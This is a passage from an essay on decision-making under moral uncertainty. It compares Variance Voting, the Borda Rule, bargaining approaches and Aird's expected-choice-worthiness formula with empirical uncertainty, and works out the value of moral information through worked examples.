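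Baker considers whether rescaling could also cure fanaticism and concludes that the drawbacks are too great. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a joke religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Most people would say she should put much more effort into helping the poor than into bowling, but if both views have equal influence, she has no reason to. The example works because people do seem able to compare what is at stake on these two views. This weakens the reply that Variance Voting is only for theories whose stakes can't be compared.

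Gustafsson, who had earlier defended My Favourite Theory with Olle Torpman, raises a different problem in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that following My Favourite Theory can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices, according to every theory they have any credence in. He argues the same of My Favourite Option, the Borda Rule and normalising by variance.

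An invented case shows how this can happen with Variance Voting. A woman has equal credence in three theories and receives three offers, one after another. Each offer is worth +1 on two of the theories and −10 on the other, which is a different theory each time. Refusing an offer is worth 0 on all three. Because there are only two options each time, Variance Voting amounts to a majority vote, and she accepts every offer. Her total is −8 on each theory, but it would have been 0 if she had refused them all.

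She would avoid this if she treated the three offers as one decision and rescaled the theories across all possible combinations. But people don't usually know what choices are coming, and Baker says that MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour rescaling across only the options available at the time. This objection seems more serious than the one about Dudeism, because it doesn't require anyone to compare stakes between theories.

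### The Borda Rule

When all the theories are ordinal, there are no gaps to rescale. MacAskill borrows a method from elections, with theories as the voters and credences as the weights of their votes. On each theory, an option scores one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. The person then multiplies each score by their credence in that theory and adds up the results for each option.

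MacAskill's main example is Julia, a judge who is nearly sure that the defendant, Smith, is innocent. A crowd outside wants a conviction and will riot if she acquits him, killing several people. If she calls for a retrial, a later court will find Smith innocent, when a riot is much less likely. Julia has credence in three theories:

- Utilitarianism (0.35): guilty, then retrial, then innocent
- Common sense (0.34): retrial, then innocent, then guilty
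- Deontology (0.31): innocent, then retrial, then guilty

| Verdict | Utilitarianism | Common sense | Deontology | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.60 |
| Retrial | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Innocent | −2 | 0 | 2 | −0.08 |

Julia should call for a retrial. Under My Favourite Theory, she would convict a man she believes is innocent, even though that is the worst option according to theories to which she gives 65% of her credence. She is also certain that a retrial is at least second best.

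Election theorists often prefer methods that pick any option that wins every head-to-head vote. These methods would also choose a retrial. MacAskill rejects them because, unlike the Borda Rule, they can switch to an option that a theory ranks lower when one's credence in that theory rises. In one of his cases, a military commander's credence in a strict non-consequentialist theory rises from about 6% to about 21%. One such method then switches from equipping her soldiers more heavily to bombing a munitions factory, which that theory ranks lower.

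But the Borda Rule can fail to favour a compromise. If someone has equal credence in two theories with opposite rankings, all the options tie. This would happen in Susan's case if she knew only the rankings. Splitting the drug comes second on both views, so the rule would score it no higher than giving the whole drug to one patient. MacAskill accepts such ties because he thinks people should be neutral about risk by default, and preferring the middle option would be a form of risk aversion. Tarsney objects that the rule seems to treat ordinal theories as if they were cardinal. An option loses the same number of points for each step down the ranking, although the theories don't define the size of the steps.

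The verdict also depends on how one lists the options. Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing, flick a switch to divert it, killing one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. Given her credences in utilitarianism and two kinds of Kantianism, flicking the switch scores 0.5, doing nothing 0.4 and pushing −0.9. Now suppose she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same result. If she counts these as two options, each still scores 0.5, but doing nothing now scores 0.6 and wins.

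MacAskill says this objection would be devastating if it had no answer. His answer is to give each option a size and count sizes instead of options. If the three original options each have a size of one-third, the two ways of flicking the switch have one-sixth each, and the original order returns. This works for duplicates, but he leaves people to judge sizes by intuition, which won't be easy when the options are less alike.

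Under the Borda Rule, a losing option can still affect the result. In another of MacAskill's examples, a manager choosing among candidates A, B and C should hire C, but should hire B if A drops out. MacAskill replies that every voting method theorists endorse has this feature, so it is no reason to prefer a different one. That is a fair defence of the Borda Rule against other voting methods, but it does little to answer someone who doubts that voting is the right model.

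The problem also arises with realistic options. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how to compare charitable causes, tried several rules on the same nine projects. When they added a tenth, on the worst pest-control practices, the Borda Rule divided the money very differently, while the results of most other rules barely changed.

### Bargaining and parliaments

A commenter on Aird's post rejected these calculations because they thought a correct solution couldn't depend on cardinal scores and needed some rationality, which ruled out the Borda Rule. They preferred to imagine an agent for each theory, with influence in proportion to its credence, and let the agents make binding contracts. The moral parliament is similar: delegates for each theory debate and make deals.

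Delegates can make deals that reflect how much is at stake for each theory without comparing the theories' units. T1's delegate cares a great deal about whether Devon eats fish and might care much less about which concert he goes to. T2's delegate might have the opposite priorities. They could agree that Devon will eat tofu and go to the concert that T2's delegate prefers. Each delegate would then give up something minor by its own theory's standards.

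Working out exactly what the delegates would agree to is harder. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in economics. It selects the option with the largest product of the bargainers' gains over what happens if talks fail, with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that bargainer's theory. But the talks are imaginary, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed. Lloyd describes three possible assumptions: a lottery to decide which theory to follow, the worst outcome according to each theory, and whatever happens if the person does nothing. The result also depends on which decisions the delegates bargain over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer MEC to bargaining.

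Lloyd's main example is a donor with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. On each theory, a dollar to the preferred cause does five times as much good as a dollar to the other. Under both My Favourite Theory and MEC, she should give everything to global health. Lloyd thinks a 60–40 split is more appropriate. Nash bargaining gives that split if the fallback is the worst outcome on each theory, but it may not when value on a theory isn't linear in the money given. Lloyd therefore proposes giving each theory its share of the person's resources as property, which its representative can spend or trade.

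Whether this is better than MEC depends on whether moral uncertainty is like other uncertainty. Suppose a donor wants only to save lives and thinks one of two charities is 60% likely to be the better one. If the possible gains were equal, the donor would give everything to that charity. Lloyd argues that moral uncertainty is different enough to justify splitting, and finds the intuition for splitting more robust in the moral case. People without that intuition have less reason to give up MEC.

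The choice between these rules can matter more than the choice of moral theory. In July 2025 Rethink Priorities argued that people should be less certain about which causes to prioritise, partly because the rules give such different results. Under the same moral and factual assumptions, at least three-quarters of a budget could go to global health, animal welfare or preventing global catastrophes, depending on the rule. In October 2025 Hayley Clatterbuck presented moral parliament tools that donors can customise. There is still no consensus on fanaticism, and in December 2025 the forum writer Bentham's Bulldog published the post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*.

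Some practical advice now favours dividing donations. In November 2026, Stan Pinsent urged donors to diversify under uncertainty by giving through a Cross-Cause Fund. This suits money, which is easy to divide, but it helps Julia less because she can't find Smith 35% guilty. Lloyd extends the property approach to all-or-nothing choices like hers, but its main attraction is the proportional split, which she can't make.

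## Adding empirical uncertainty and the value of moral information

In Devon's original calculation, buying a fish curry is certain to cause 1,000 units of fish suffering. But one more sale might not lead anyone to catch or farm more fish, or the fish might die less painfully than he expects. He also might not enjoy the meal. In the last post in the reading order, Aird deals with such doubts by using moral theories to score outcomes instead of actions. Under both of Devon's theories, his choice of curry matters only because of its results.

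Aird calls the new rule Maximising Expected Choice-worthiness, accounting for Empirical uncertainty, or MEC-E. The score of an action A is

EC(A) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) × CWᵢ(Oⱼ) × C(Tᵢ)

where P(Oⱼ | A) is the probability that the action leads to outcome Oⱼ. The other terms are the same as in MEC, except that CWᵢ now scores outcomes. The sum runs over every theory and every outcome that at least one of the theories cares about.

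| Outcome | Value on T1 (credence 0.25) | Value on T2 (credence 0.75) | Chance with fish curry | Chance with tofu curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish are harmed | −100 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Devon enjoys his meal a lot | 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Weighted by Devon's credences, harm to fish is worth 0.25 × −100 = −25, and an enjoyable meal is worth 10 because both theories value it equally. Multiplying these values by their chances gives:

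- Fish curry: (0.8 × −25) + (0.95 × 10) = −10.5
- Tofu curry: (0.1 × −25) + (0.5 × 10) = 2.5

Devon should still buy the tofu, though its lead has shrunk from 20 units to 13. He could reach the same answer without numbers. The fish curry is much more likely to harm fish and only somewhat more likely to please him. If fish matter at all, harming them is much worse than a dull dinner.

Aird called the proposal "arguably quite obvious", which seems right for theories with a common scale. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, already estimates both how likely bednets are to save a child's life and how good that would be compared with doubling a very poor person's income. MacAskill and colleagues assume in their book that the facts are certain, but only for simplicity. The closest earlier statement Aird found was a 2010 forum post, whose author calculated an option's expected utility under each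 of two sets of values and then averaged the results, weighted by credence.

People can make the model as detailed as they like. Devon could replace the 0.8 with the product of three probabilities: that his purchase gets fish killed, that they die inhumanely, and that they are conscious enough for this to harm them. If he put these at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, the product would be 0.28, and the two curries would tie if the tofu figures stayed the same.

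The last of those factors needs care, because doubts about fish consciousness can be partly moral. People don't have to classify each doubt as moral or empirical, but they shouldn't count the same doubt twice. If Devon's credence in T1 is only 0.25 because he doubts that fish are conscious, he shouldn't also lower the probability of harm for that reason.

### What the formula assumes

Devon's two outcomes can happen together, in which case the formula adds their values. This works for his two forms of utilitarianism, but not for a theory on which pleasure is worthless when it comes from an animal's suffering. To include that theory, Devon would have to list complete outcomes, such as "fish are harmed and he enjoys the meal", and score each as a whole.

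The formula also uses the same probabilities whichever theory is true. This is a mistake when an action's results depend on which theory is true, as with the two buttons in the earlier example based on Podgorski's argument. Popper and Hänni (2023) show in *Moral Experiments* that using the same probabilities also leaves out the value of learning about morality. In their main example, someone has equal credence in a theory that favours being vegan and one that favours eating meat, and on each theory the right diet is a million units better than the wrong one. They can toss a coin to choose a diet for life, or pay $100 for a class in butchering a chicken that will certainly show them which theory is right. Both options lead to each diet half the time, so a calculation that ignores how the diet they choose after the class depends on which theory is true makes the class look 100 units worse.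 The class is actually 499,900 units better, because after it they will always choose the right diet.

The same thing happens if Devon, in the original case, can find out which theory is true before he orders. He would have a 0.75 chance of eating fish and a 0.25 chance of eating tofu. If he applies those chances under both theories, learning first scores (0.75 × −15) + (0.25 × 5) = −10. But he would eat fish only if T2 were true, so the correct score is 8.75. This limitation is awkward because Aird planned to cover the value of moral information next.

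On some theories, acts matter in themselves. For example, lying may be wrong whatever it leads to. Aird treats "having lied" as an outcome that has probability 1 if the person lies, so for such a theory the formula reduces to ordinary MEC. If motives matter on a theory, the person can include the probability that they would be acting from a good one. This approach seems a good way to handle lying, but it is less clear how it applies to risk. A theory might prohibit any act with more than a 5% chance of killing someone but allow smaller risks. Multiplying the badness of a death by its probability would misrepresent that theory.

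Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues that nobody can plausibly take moral and empirical uncertainty into account at the same time. MacAskill and colleagues reply that his argument relies on a dominance principle, which people should reject if they are unsure how risk-averse morality requires them to be.

Popper and Hänni, drawing on Podgorski and others, set out a single solution to these problems. Each theory assigns one value to the whole action, using the probabilities that would hold if that theory were true, and the person then weights those values by their credence in each theory. In Devon's extended case, this gives the same totals as Aird's formula. It also allows each theory its own treatment of risk and values the butchery class correctly.

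No version of the calculation covers theories or outcomes that the person hasn't thought of. In the comments, Aird tentatively suggested combining the result with a second model, such as a rule against doing anything irreversible or wildly contrary to common sense, and weighting each by the person's confidence in it.

### Julia's rankings

For theories that only rank options, Aird keeps the Borda Rule unchanged but has each theory rank the actions in light of their risks. In the revised case, Julia, the judge, thinks the crowd is 90% likely to riot if she finds Smith innocent. If she calls for a retrial, there is a 95% chance that the later court will acquit him, and a 30% chance of a riot if it does. Aird's post also contains a second set of figures, with riot risks of 70% and 30%, for outcomes labelled M and C that Aird never defines. This set looks like a leftover from a draft, because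 the first set fits both the story and Aird's explanation of the result.

Aird says that, given these risks, an innocent verdict ranks above a retrial under both utilitarianism and common sense. The ranking under deontology does not change.

| Verdict | Utilitarianism (0.35) | Common sense (0.34) | Deontology (0.31) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.60 |
| Retrial | −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |
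| Innocent | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.30 |

Julia should now find Smith innocent, whereas before she should have called for a retrial. The arithmetic is correct, but the new utilitarian ranking doesn't fit the stated risks. A retrial has about a 29% chance of leading to a riot (0.95 × 0.3), compared with 90% for an innocent verdict. Utilitarianism also still ranks a guilty verdict first, so convicting Smith must be less bad under utilitarianism than a 90% chance of a riot. An innocent verdict could then rank above a retrial only if the delay and expense were more than half as bad as a riot that kills several people. Even on the leftover figures, they would have to be about a quarter as bad.

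Changing only the common-sense ranking would make "innocent" win, by 0.60 to 0 for a retrial. But that change isn't obvious either, because on the common-sense view, convicting an innocent man would have to be about twelve times as bad as the riot, leaving aside the costs of a retrial. If neither ranking changes, Julia should still call for a retrial.

A commenter on the EA Forum raised a deeper problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain rationality conditions must act as if they had a cardinal scale. For example, someone who prefers a 20% chance of A to an 80% chance of B, with nothing otherwise in either case, must value A at least four times as much as B. So if Julia's theories can consistently rank all such gambles, they are cardinal, and Variance Voting is the right rule for them. If they can't, it is unclear where the rankings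 in the table come from. Aird was inclined not to turn ordinal theories into cardinal ones, but admitted he didn't really understand how ordinal theories are supposed to work.

### Normalising in the right order

Aird also adapts Variance Voting for cardinal theories with no common scale, and calls the result Normalised MEC-E. In the post's wording, Devon first multiplies each outcome's score on each theory by his credence in that theory and sums the results for each outcome. He then rescales these combined scores by their variance and weights them by the probability that each action leads to each outcome.

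The first step adds units that supposedly can't be compared, and the rescaling comes too late to correct this. Suppose there were no exchange rate between T1 and T2. The combined scores would be −25 for harming fish and 10 for an enjoyable meal, which again gives −10.5 for fish curry and 2.5 for tofu. Dividing both totals by the same standard deviation can't change which is higher. Now suppose Devon had measured T1 in units a hundred times as large, so that the harm scored −1 and the enjoyment 0.1. The combined scores would be −0.25 and 7.525, giving totals of 6.95 for fish curry and 3.74 for tofu. Fish curry now scores higher, although neither theory has changed.

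Subtracting the mean from the two outcome scores wouldn't help, because they would always become −1 and +1, however bad the harm was compared with the pleasure. An earlier version of the procedure, which Aird describes in a footnote, has the same flaw because it also combines the theories before normalising. Aird warned that this part of the post went beyond existing academic work and asked readers to report errors, but no commenter mentioned this flaw.

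The solution is to work out each action's expected score on each theory, normalise each theory separately across the actions, and only then weight by credence. With two curries, the fish curry wins by 0.5 to −0.5 whatever units Devon uses, as it did under ordinary Variance Voting. The table adds a vegetable stew with a 0.1 chance of harming fish and a 0.9 chance of pleasing him.

| Option | Expected score on T1 | Expected score on T2 | Rescaled T1 | Rescaled T2 | Weighted total |
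|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish curry | −70.5 | 9.5 | −1.41 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Tofu curry | −5 | 5 | 0.64 | −1.41 | −0.89 |
| Vegetable stew | −1 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The stew wins, and dividing every T1 score by 100 would leave the last three columns exactly as they are.

### The missing post on moral information

Aird promised a post on moral information and on when to postpone a decision to learn more, but never added it to the sequence. Aird gives its main idea in a few remarks. In a footnote, Aird says that Julia might see how much depends on the risk of a riot, or on how each theory should rank her options, and wait until she knows more. In a comment, Aird describes the plan as doing what people usually advise for sensitivity analysis, "but for moral uncertainty too".

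Aird had modelled Devon's choice in Guesstimate, an online tool for calculating with uncertain quantities. Its sensitivity analysis shows how much a result depends on each input. The choice was most sensitive to how much suffering the fish meal would cause. It was considerably less sensitive to the next two inputs, how much T1 cares about that suffering and how much Devon would enjoy the fish. Aird wasn't yet sure how to interpret these results.

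A simpler approach is to ask how much each input would have to change, with the others fixed, before Devon should order something else. These are the thresholds for the extended case with two curries.

| Input | Current value | Fish curry becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in T1 | 0.25 | below about 0.06 |
| Chance that the fish curry harms fish | 0.8 | below 0.28 |
| Badness of the harm on T1 | 100 | below about 26 |
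| Chance that he enjoys the fish curry a lot | 0.95 | no possible value |

Devon therefore has no reason to read reviews of the fish curry before ordering. He should choose tofu even if he were certain to love the curry.

Value-of-information analysis also accounts for how likely each discovery is and how much Devon would gain from it. In the original case, where he is certain of the empirical facts, his best choice now is tofu, which scores 5. If he could first learn which theory is true, he would have a 0.25 chance of learning that it is T1 and eating tofu, and a 0.75 chance of learning that it is T2 and eating fish. His expected score would be (0.25 × 5) + (0.75 × 10) = 8.75. Perfect moral information is therefore worth 8.75 − 5 = 3.75 units to him. This is less than the pleasure of one tofu curry, but the information would be worth far more if it could guide a thousand meals.

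An argument against T1 has value for this decision only if it could lower his credence in T1 below 0.05. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.10, for example, wouldn't change his order. An argument for T1 wouldn't change it either, because he is already buying tofu.

The same method can compare the value of moral and empirical research, as Aird hoped to do. In the extended case, learning the true theory would raise Devon's expected score from 2.5 to 5.875, a gain of 3.375. Learning whether this fish curry would harm fish is worth only 1.4, because there is a 0.2 chance that it would not, in which case he would gain 7 units by switching.

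### Larger decisions and weaker evidence

MacAskill and colleagues apply this method to much larger decisions in chapter 9 of their book. The head of a foundation has $10 million to give either to the Against Malaria Foundation, which can provide an extra healthy year of human life for every $100, or to campaigns to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that sparing a hen from a cage has no value, and has a 1% credence that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The malaria grant would provide 100,000 healthy years. The hen campaigns would be worth 3.8 million healthy years if sparing a hen has that value, or 38,000 in expectation, so she should choose the malaria grant.

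If she could learn the truth first, there is a 1% chance she would switch and gain the equivalent of 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years in expectation, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices. In another example, a student choosing between helping her family and helping strangers abroad should be willing to spend just over sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics, if that would settle the question. MacAskill and colleagues note that she might learn most of what she needs in far less time, and that the years lost from the end of a career may be the most valuable.

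They accept the obvious objection that nobody can buy moral certainty, and recalculate for evidence that may be wrong. If the foundation's head thinks the weight of philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, investigating it is worth about $2.3 million. The value falls to about $300,000 at 75% and to nothing at 70%, because she would then fund malaria nets whatever the philosophers concluded.

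Devon's case works the same way. A source that identifies the true theory 90% of the time has a 0.7 chance of favouring T2. If it does, his credence in T1 would fall to about 0.036 and he would switch to fish. The source is worth exactly 1 unit to him, compared with 3.75 for perfect information. A source that is less than about 86% reliable can't change his order, so it is worth nothing.

So inconclusive evidence can still be valuable, but its value can fall to zero well before it stops being informative. Nobody knows how reliable moral philosophy is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often study has changed one's mind in the past and how much those changes mattered. Tarsney objected that such changes may be a sign of overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this is sometimes true, but reply that overconfidence can also keep people from changing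 their minds when they should. That is fair, but it doesn't tell us how reliable moral philosophy is. Their examples show that moral research could be worth a great deal, but not how much it is actually worth.

In *The Moral Value of Information*, Askell (2017) points out that two equal credences can differ in resilience, meaning how much new evidence it takes to change them. Someone should give heads a 50% chance both for a coin they know nothing about and for one that has landed heads half the time in a million flips, but five heads in a row should change their view of the first coin much more. In her medical example, a new drug extends life by either two or ten years, with equal probability, while the established drugs give five years on average. A trial that showed how long the new drug extends life would add 1.5 years per future patient, because doctors could stop using the drug if it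 gave only two years. Askell concludes that when two projects have the same expected value, people should generally favour the one with less evidence behind it, because they can learn more from it. She defends the same conclusion in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* (Askell, 2019).

Her argument is about evidence for how well projects work, but it applies to moral credences too. A week's reading might easily lower Devon's credence in T1 below 0.05 if he has only just thought of it, but probably won't if his credence is still 0.25 after ten years of study.

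### Do antirealists have anything to learn?

MacAskill and colleagues define moral information broadly, as anything that ought to change a person's credence in some fundamental moral claim. It can be an argument, an intuition or an experience, as well as knowledge of a moral fact. This definition is meant to allow that Devon could find moral information even if there are no moral facts. Many antirealists can accept it, but not those who think that no evidence could ever give anyone a reason to change their moral views. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that non-cognitivists have great difficulty explaining moral uncertainty.

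Popper and Hänni say more about what an antirealist could learn. In one of their examples, a person who usually lies when a friend asks about an unflattering dress tells the truth for once. The friend reacts exactly as expected, but the person finds that honesty didn't feel wrong. A realist could treat that feeling as evidence about morality, and an antirealist could treat it as a step towards working out what they care about. Other antirealists also see a point in taking moral uncertainty seriously. One who commented on Rethink Priorities' 2025 post rejected the idea that antirealists can simply endorse whatever views seem best to them, and said their own antirealism wasn't the "anything goes" type.

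This works for people who have settled values they don't yet fully know, but not for those whose values are under-defined in the way Gloor describes. If Devon's values are under-defined, there is no true theory for him to discover, and the figure of 3.75 units has no meaning for him.
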